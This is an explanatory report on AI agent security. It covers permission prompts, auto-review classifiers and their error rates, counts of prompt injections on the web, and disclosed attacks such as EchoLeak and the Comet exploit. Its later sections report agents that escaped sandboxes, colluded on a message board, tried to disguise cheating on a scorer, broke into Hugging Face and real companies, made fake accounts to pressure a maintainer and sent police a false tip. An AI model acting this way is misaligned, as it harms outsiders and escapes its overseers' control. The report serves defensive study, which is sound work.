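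OpenAI maintains an index of public web addresses found by a crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. Before an agent automatically loads a page, software checks whether the exact address is in the index. If it is, the page loads, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain something from the user's conversation. If it isn't, ChatGPT either has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may carry information from the conversation.

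A supplier's public price page would probably pass. A link with the contents of the manager's email added to it would not be in the index, whichever site it led to. Many harmless addresses will also be missing, such as a page published this morning or a quotation made for one customer, and each can trigger another warning. According to OpenAI, the check also covers page visits in Atlas and both searches and page visits in Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from many sources.

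OpenAI claims only that the check prevents data from leaking unnoticed through the web address itself. The agent may still read hostile instructions or false prices on a page that passes.

### Approval before consequential actions

Limits on sites and files leave some harmful actions possible, so most products also ask the user for permission before certain steps. Codex asks before it edits files outside the project or runs a command that needs network access. It also asks before taking a destructive action through a connected app, but this depends on the app's developer having labeled the action as destructive.

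Permission prompts are the control best suited to an agent that oversteps with no attacker involved, but they are useful only if the person answering reads them. If the printer agent tries to open an account with the third supplier, a prompt lets the manager decide whether the company wants one, which a list of sites can't determine.

### Narrow and temporary permissions

A company can reduce the number of permission prompts by deciding in advance what each agent may do. Many agents run with their user's access, which is usually far more than one task needs. Microsoft has begun to give agents their own identities, and its *Secure agentic AI for your frontier transformation* (2026) describes how companies can apply access rules to those identities as they do to staff.

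In October 2026, Microsoft announced a more ambitious version in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes how it is meant to work. Dynamic Permissions limits an agent's access to what its assignment requires and the time needed to finish it, and never grants more access than the employee it works for has. A separate service keeps assessing the agent's risk as it works. If the agent meets untrusted material or strays from its assignment, the company can stop it from changing data but still let it read. The company can also require a person's approval or, at the highest risk, isolate or stop the agent.

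This addresses a weakness of fixed permissions, which stay equally broad throughout a task. It might also have caught the invoice agent that tried to renew a subscription, if the company's systems require separate permissions for signing a contract and paying a bill. But the risk assessment is a probabilistic control, so permissions narrow only when it detects a risk.

The preview also does much less than the announced design. Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, tried it on 17 November and found that it did not support many types of resource. For some apps it reported only that it could not check. One feature he describes lets a company name pairs of roles that no single identity may hold together, such as creating invoices and approving payments. Bradley expects almost no uptake in its current form. The same week, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview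 that extends just-in-time access to AI agents. Under this arrangement, which companies already use for administrators, someone activates a powerful role only when a task requires it.

### Approval fatigue

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but people can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the comparison is only suggestive.

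Many users avoid the permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff.

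Anthropic also directly measured how much attention people pay to permission prompts. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work with an agent in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

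Real users might read more carefully than the testers, who were not protecting their own files. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Even if real users did three times as well, they would miss more than half of such commands.

A sandbox reduces permission prompts because actions inside it need no approval. *Claude Code sandboxing* reports an 84% reduction in Anthropic's internal tests. Fewer prompts make an agent much less tiresome to use, but they probably don't make people good reviewers. The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts.

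### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions that would otherwise need approval. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, partly because programmers can review and undo such edits later. Commands, web requests and changes outside the project go through a fast yes-or-no check that tends to block. If this check flags an action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning before it decides.

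The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the web pages and files that the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't reach the classifier directly. ROPE protects its router in the same way. Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations, because if the agent has reasoned its way to a bad decision, they might persuade the classifier to approve it. A separate probe scans incoming text for injections and adds a warning when it finds one.

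When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. A false alarm therefore usually requires only one more attempt, but an agent that keeps trying also gets several chances to find an action the classifier will allow.

### Published error rates

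When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published error rates measured on three sets of actions. The first set contained harmless, real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second contained real overeager actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained synthetic data leaks.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Data leaks missed (1,000) |
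|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the fast check would have stopped. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff, and it calls 17% "the honest number". With only 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overeager actions that somebody noticed, so it provides little evidence about mistakes too subtle for either the employee or the later review to catch.

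In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program, and the agent might overwrite the project's history, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. A keyword filter would do no better, because the difficulty is deciding how much a vague request permits.

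Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false positives alone could produce a similar figure, even if Gusto's agents never tried anything dangerous. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 independent harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one wrong block.

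OpenAI has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found another way in 4 of the 7 refused cases, so the user had to step in 3 times instead of 720.

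OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injections in three serious categories. Including less serious categories such as data tampering lowered the injection rate to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of those misses harmless. These rates don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's at catching overeager agents, because synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than the real ones behind Anthropic's 17%.

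### Comparisons with people and outside tests

Anthropic gave auto mode the same dangerous commands that its paid testers had seen, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. This is strong evidence that auto mode's classifier is better than a typical distracted user at spotting obvious danger. The study is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

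Its comparison of real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that an automated safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve each step. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged in each group. Without the rate of serious cases across all sessions, readers can't tell how much of the difference is due to auto mode.

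Outside testers have found more attacks that get through. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there were very few successful attacks for it to prevent. The effect of a reviewer is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The testers used their own browser tools for both products, so the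 results don't cover the safeguards in either company's Chrome extension.

In the worst published result, Claude Code in auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich ran the test, which BestHub summarises in *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* They wrote 128 scenarios around routine jobs, such as cancelling a task or restarting a service, and varied how clearly the request identified its target.

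These scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since it first released auto mode. The rate also covers the whole system, including any dangerous edits inside the project that never went to the classifier. But ambiguous requests are common in offices, and an agent is most likely to overstep when handling them. A manager who relies on auto mode can lower the risk by saying exactly which files or accounts the agent may change.

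### Actions that no reviewer sees

Auto-review checks an action only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or make a request that looks innocent. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as well.

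## Attacks found on the web and against deployed agents

Researchers wrote nearly all the attacks in the tests described so far, so an operator can't use the results to estimate how often an agent will meet a hostile page in ordinary use. Several teams have searched the public web for planted instructions and found thousands, most of them crude and aimed at scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) rather than at private data. Security researchers found the most serious flaws in deployed agents by attacking the products, and reported them to the makers. There are far fewer real thefts involving an AI tool in the public record, and in the largest one it is unclear how much the tool mattered.

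### Counting injections on public pages

The most detailed count is by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They analysed 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, individual sites), taken from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. Software searched each page for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The researchers then reviewed the matches, partly in groups of near-identical cases, and removed tutorials, documentation and news articles that only quoted an injection.

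They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. About one page in 124,000 contained an injection. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, found another 3,312 injections, for a total of 15,387. Those searches looked only for known phrases, so their results don't count toward the prevalence estimate.

The earlier example of false alarms used a rate of 100 hostile pages per million. At 8 per million, a filter that catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages would raise about 1,250 false alarms for every true one.

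### What the search shows about keyword filters

The search, in effect a very large keyword filter, matched 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, slightly more than half of which were harmless. That is a good result for attacks this rare. The false positive rate was about 9 pages in a million, far below that of a typical classifier, because ordinary pages hardly ever contain the phrases it searched for.

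The harmless matches are mostly in writing about security. Google ran a similar search and also found that most simple matches came from research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection. One article on the subject opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses.

Nobody reviewed the pages that didn't match the search, so the number of missed injections is unknown, and Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The search would miss an instruction that reads like a normal business email, the kind of attack OpenAI considers most effective.

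Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections in the collection, so a short list of phrases would stop most of the known ones with very little effort. But attackers who copy well-known phrases are probably not the ones operators should worry about most.

### Who plants the instructions and why

Site operators introduced 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% came from outside contributors, such as companies posting job advertisements, and 2% from people commenting on forums, blogs or social media. The table shows the aims of the injections in the whole collection. Some injections had several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

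| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 10 |

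Many of the people who wrote these injections seem to be website owners who object to AI companies taking their work. Most of the disruptive injections are only requests for nonsense, but 157 contain destructive commands, such as deleting files or database tables. These 157 and the 13 injections aimed at obtaining confidential information make up about 1% of the collection.

About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends along with a page. A harness that passes only the text of the page to the model would never expose it to these, so the total overstates what a typical browsing agent would read. Khodayari and colleagues also counted every match in a header as genuine without further review, which is reasonable because such phrases have no other reason to be there.

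A human visitor would not see 87% of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues suggest using invisibility as a warning sign. A harness could also discard hidden text before the model receives it, but this would not stop injections in visible text, such as a hostile product review.

### How often models obeyed

To measure the effect of these injections, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers read every answer. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models did so in 4.2% of their runs and closed commercial models in 0.6%.

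| Form of the page | Injection followed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The rates in the last two rows are low partly because many of those pages were too long for the model, which then produced no usable answer. The comparison between plain text and the snapshot is fairer, because few runs failed with either. Plain text was more than three times as risky as the snapshot, probably because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Developers who convert pages to plain text to save tokens should remove the hidden passages first.

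In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it, so a warning in an agent's answer does not prove that the agent resisted.

Multiplying the two results gives a rough estimate that a model reading random web pages would encounter and follow one of these injections about once in 8 million pages, usually producing a spoiled summary. But agents don't read pages at random. Injections were more common than usual on job listing and shopping sites, even fairly popular ones, so a recruiter's agent would encounter far more of them. The models in this test had no tools, so the results don't show what an agent with access to a mailbox would have done after following an injection.

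### Signs of growth and criminal use

Google searched several editions of Common Crawl for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and finished with a human review. Its April 2026 post reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google found pranks, attempts to win favourable mentions from AI assistants, text meant to keep AI systems away, and a few attempts to steal data. The attempts to steal data or delete files were mostly simple and seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

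The 32% figure has received more attention than it warrants, because Google published no counts with it. If its malicious category was about as small as the 170 destructive or data-seeking injections in the other study, the increase amounts to some 54 cases, which a single operator could produce by copying one text across a site. At this rate the number would triple in a year, but such pages would still be very rare. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can automate their work. The forecast is plausible, but the scan is weak evidence for it.

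The security company Forcepoint published a parallel report. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* is more alarming, concluding that attackers are already using web-based injection in real attacks. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, and it used the company's own monitoring data. Its examples include pages designed to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a stranger. In December 2025 it reported a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get the ad past an AI reviewer, which it believed was the first reported case of its kind.

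These real attempts at fraud show that some criminals consider the method worth trying, but not that it works. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advertisement checker in actual use. It also rates severity by the author's apparent aim, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. One example it rates as critical is a notice in the footer of a personal website.

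### What page counts leave out

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, so it excludes most social media. A site can also show hostile text only to visitors that look like AI agents. The search by Khodayari and colleagues did not cover text inside images and may have missed instructions that were disguised or written in other languages.

The larger gap is that many attacks never appear on a public page. Agents also read emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and customer forms, which crawlers don't collect. A criminal who wants one company's data has good reason to send that company a single carefully written message instead of posting it where researchers will find it. Such an attack would not be counted, although it could do more damage than all 15,387 injections combined.

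The counts also cover only the first step of an attack, planting the instruction. A planted instruction does harm only if an agent reads it, the model follows it, and the harness allows the resulting action. Incident reports cover only harm that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. The companies that run agents are best placed to measure what happens between planting and harm, since they hold the logs.

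### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Security researchers, not criminals, found the best-known flaws in deployed agents. In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot answers questions using its user's emails, files and chats, so it could reach nearly everything the user could. To exploit the flaw, an outsider only had to send the user an email. The user didn't need to open it, because Copilot might retrieve it later while answering a question and then disclose private data.

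Microsoft had three relevant controls. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limited the sites from which an answer could load content. Aim bypassed all three. The classifier misclassified the message as ordinary correspondence, the link filter missed some kinds of link, and the browser rule allowed a Microsoft service that could relay data to unapproved sites.

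A classifier and a limit on destinations fail for different reasons, but EchoLeak shows that a patient attacker can get past one layer at a time. Two of these three controls were ordinary software rules that worked as written but didn't cover every route.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customer had been affected. The case shows that a working attack route existed in a widely used product with its normal defences switched on, but it is not evidence that anyone lost data.

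### An expired domain on Salesforce's trusted list

In September 2025, Noma Security described a flaw in Agentforce, the agent platform of the business software company Salesforce. Many companies put a Salesforce form on their website to collect potential customers' details. Anyone can fill in the form, and the text goes into the company's customer database. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, the agent read the stranger's text while it had access to other customer records.

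The main safeguard against a leak here was an allowlist of sites, but it still included an expired domain that had once belonged to Salesforce. Noma bought the domain for about $5, and the allowlist would then have let customer data go to Noma's server.

The allowlist worked as designed, but a domain on it had changed owners. Noma's purchase shows that such a domain can cost an attacker very little, so an operator should regularly check who owns each listed domain.

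Salesforce regained control of the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses, so that its AI agents could no longer send output to any others. This closes the route for leaks, but strangers can still write text that the agent will read. That is hard to avoid because the form exists to collect their messages.

### Perplexity's Comet browser

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can read pages and act on them. Brave, which makes a competing browser with its own assistant, reported in August 2025 that Comet passed page content to its model without properly separating it from the user's request. In Brave's demonstration, the user asked for a summary of a Reddit page. Instructions in a stranger's comment on that page led the assistant to collect a login code from the user's email and disclose it publicly. An attacker could have used the code to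 take over the user's Perplexity account.

The most important of browsers' long-standing protections against hostile sites stops code on one site from reading data on another, so a page on Reddit can't read a visitor's email. It didn't help here because the assistant opened the mailbox as the user would have, rather than through code on a page, and the user was already logged in. Reputation lists would not have helped either, since Reddit and the email service are both legitimate sites.

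Brave recommended that browsers keep the user's request separate from page content, check each proposed action against that request, and ask the user before sensitive steps. It also advised keeping agentic browsing separate from everyday browsing. This last measure seems the most dependable, because an assistant without access to the mailbox could not have fetched the code, whatever the model did. Logged-out modes limit access in the same way.

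Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A later one appeared to work, but after publishing its report, Brave said further tests showed the problem was not fully solved. In October 2025, Brave described more weaknesses in Comet and other AI browsers. Brave has a commercial interest in criticising a rival, though its demonstration was specific enough for Perplexity to check.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

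In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI blames a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. The operation involved an AI tool but was otherwise conventional.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters report on the exchange's own findings, describes the steps that led to the theft. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet development team downloaded a program that the attackers had tampered with. In September, a second engineer went through a fake job interview and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to start the theft.

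Several controls had already fallen short by then. After the June infection, Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the security software on the second engineer's computer did not detect the malicious code. On one wallet developer's machine, the attackers found an access token that let them deploy software on Binance's systems. The transfers then bypassed the exchange's usual withdrawal process.

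Press accounts of Binance's findings don't explain what the AI tool could access or how the attackers got it to help them. It may have followed planted instructions, or it may have done what a logged-in employee was allowed to ask for. In the second case, a filter would have had no hostile web page to catch, and the remedy would be to limit what the tool can do to one employee's computer at another employee's request.

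Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the tool the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says that "none of it required a model". He regards the hack as the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a reason to stress fake interviews, but his list closely matches Binance's account.

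The evidence doesn't suggest that the theft would have failed without the AI tool, though it might have. The attackers had broken into two engineers' computers without it and had been patient for months, so they would probably have looked for another way to reach the wallet developers. A narrower deployment permission might have stopped them whichever route they took.

Binance says it has rebuilt its wallet system and internal AI tools, replaced the affected devices and disabled the related credentials. By early November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or blocked. Binance plans to invite outside experts to review the incident, and their review may establish what the AI tool did. Segal advises engineers to run unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a temporary simulated computer. Developers of coding agents take the same precaution when they run an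 agent's commands in a sandbox.

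## Cases in which agents overstepped their task on the live internet

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems and sent the police a false tip about a murder, without an outside attacker being involved. Most seem to have been trying to finish the tasks their developers had set. Better isolation would have prevented some of these incidents, but in others developers had deliberately given the agents internet access, or the agents got round the isolation. The worst break-ins happened in tests of hacking ability, which developers run without the safeguards of their released products, so these break-ins are poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same.

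| Case | Internet access | Time from first known overstep to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Blocked, but the agents got round the block | 11 days |
| Agents on public websites | Allowed | About four months |
| Anthropic's four hacking tests | Open by mistake | Up to seven months |
| UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests | Allowed | Three days |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Allowed | About two months |

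### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit flaws in software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent attacks a program and must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet, and that agents with different tasks were supposed to work independently.

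The agents got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also broke into a cloud application run by another company's customer. OpenAI's customers were unaffected, but agents gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure.

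The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an attempt to cheat. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. A paper they read about ExploitGym led them to suspect that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

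Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour with METR, another independent research organisation. The two organisations took no payment and read about 1,300 of the agents' records, including their written reasoning. However, their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the damage from the investigation. Information on those matters therefore comes largely from OpenAI, although it had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings.

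Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. One agent paused because its instructions didn't cover running code on Hugging Face's systems. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorisation and continued. This resembles indirect prompt injection, except that the instruction came from a fellow agent with no more authority than the agent that read it.

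Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it connected them to the break-in the next day. The 11 days in the table run from the start of this episode, but OpenAI had seen signs earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service after an outage in early July, then resumed the tests on 7 July.

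OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests after the July alert, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model. It also paused a form of training on its latest models and moved risky work into stricter sandboxes. In August it called the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control, meaning that an agent acts outside its authorised scope in ways its operators fail to prevent, notice or stop.

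### Agents on public websites

In early September, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective reported that AI agents had been leaving one another messages on an obscure German wiki. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes traces of the agents on at least 12 more websites. The researchers attribute the agents to OpenAI, which had not responded to Nolan's questions when her article appeared.

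These agents had permission to use the web, and the known tasks were harmless, such as finding cancer statistics for Iowa. They made almost 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, and requested one Vanderbilt University page tens of thousands of times. They also bypassed limits on automated access to an FBI statistics site to collect crime figures. They left one person's access key where anyone could read it.

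The harm seems small, since the FBI figures were public and the researchers stress that the agents did not break into a private database. But the teacher never agreed to host the agents' messages, and the earliest known edits to the wiki date from May, about four months before the reports. An allowlist of statistics sites would have kept the agents off the wikis, though such a list is hard to write for open-ended research.

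OpenAI's August account makes the attribution more plausible. It describes rare cases during training in which agents found ways to contact each other despite having no tool for it, and suggests that they had generalised from other training in which agents were supposed to cooperate.

Researchers outside OpenAI made this activity public. Nolan reports that OpenAI has faced criticism for not disclosing what happened on the German wiki, and that some experts want regulation to force companies to disclose such incidents.

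### Anthropic's four hacking tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases the company found in July. A fourth became known in August. In every case, the agent's task was to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a flag. The prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment of an outside partner, Irregular, had left access open. None of the prompts specified which systems the agent was allowed to attack.

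Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. In four runs of one test, it had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real but continued, in some cases reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

In a very similar case at Irregular, OpenAI's models broke into a real website that shared a name with a fictional company. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a person familiar with the tests, who said the sandboxes had internet access for realism, but the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The fault may therefore have been partly a misunderstanding between people, not just a wrong setting.

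Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it in the hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. The agent used credentials from one of these companies to enter its live database. Early in the run, the agent had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided the internet it could see was simulated.

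An internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model looked for another target, scanned about 9,000 candidates and broke into a real company's systems. Much later it recognised a company's name, concluded that this was outside the exercise, and stopped. In the fourth case, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely but does not consider it more severe than the others.

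The earliest of the three cases found in July happened in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations involved in the three July cases, and neither had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said it was encouraging that Anthropic had reviewed its records but concerning that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*).

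Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the day it began the search. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Before resuming, it moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape or to use unexpected internet access. It also set rules for outside evaluators and gave METR access for an independent investigation.

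### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled, to find out what models can do. As in Anthropic's tests, the agents had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet.

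Between 25 and 28 July, some agents began acting against real people. In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two challenges, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes. The researchers told Axios that the 19 actions came from "a few connected behaviors", so the count does not represent 19 separate incidents.

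Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. That is too often to dismiss as a freak event, at least for this model under these conditions.

The maintainer didn't accept the code, and UK AISI knows of no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that UK AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test system. UK AISI then ended the tests, quarantined the environments, and worked with the code-sharing site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. It discovered the activity within three days, much sooner than in most of the other cases, but the agents had already approached real people by then.

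### The false police tip and other cases at Anthropic

On 9 October, Anthropic reported further cases from tests and from its own use of Claude. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false witness statement about an unsolved murder, and nobody noticed until two months later (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had also submitted other real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

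Loupia describes the task that led to the false tip as mundane, and Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's current model families. The incident therefore shows that an agent can harm outsiders without exceptional hacking skill. Browsing agents routinely submit forms, and a false tip submitted this way could waste investigators' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

Filtering incoming pages would not have prevented the tip, since the problem was what the agent wrote. An access rule that let the agent read pages but not submit forms would probably have prevented it. A permission prompt would probably also have worked if the person answering had read it.

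### Anthropic's experiments on cause

In July, Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, reasoning that the agents had been told they were in a simulation and had arguably believed it. By September it had changed its mind, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

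The new assessment identifies two faults, which are biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task. Both count as failures of alignment, which UK AISI defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Anthropic found no sign in these cases that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task.

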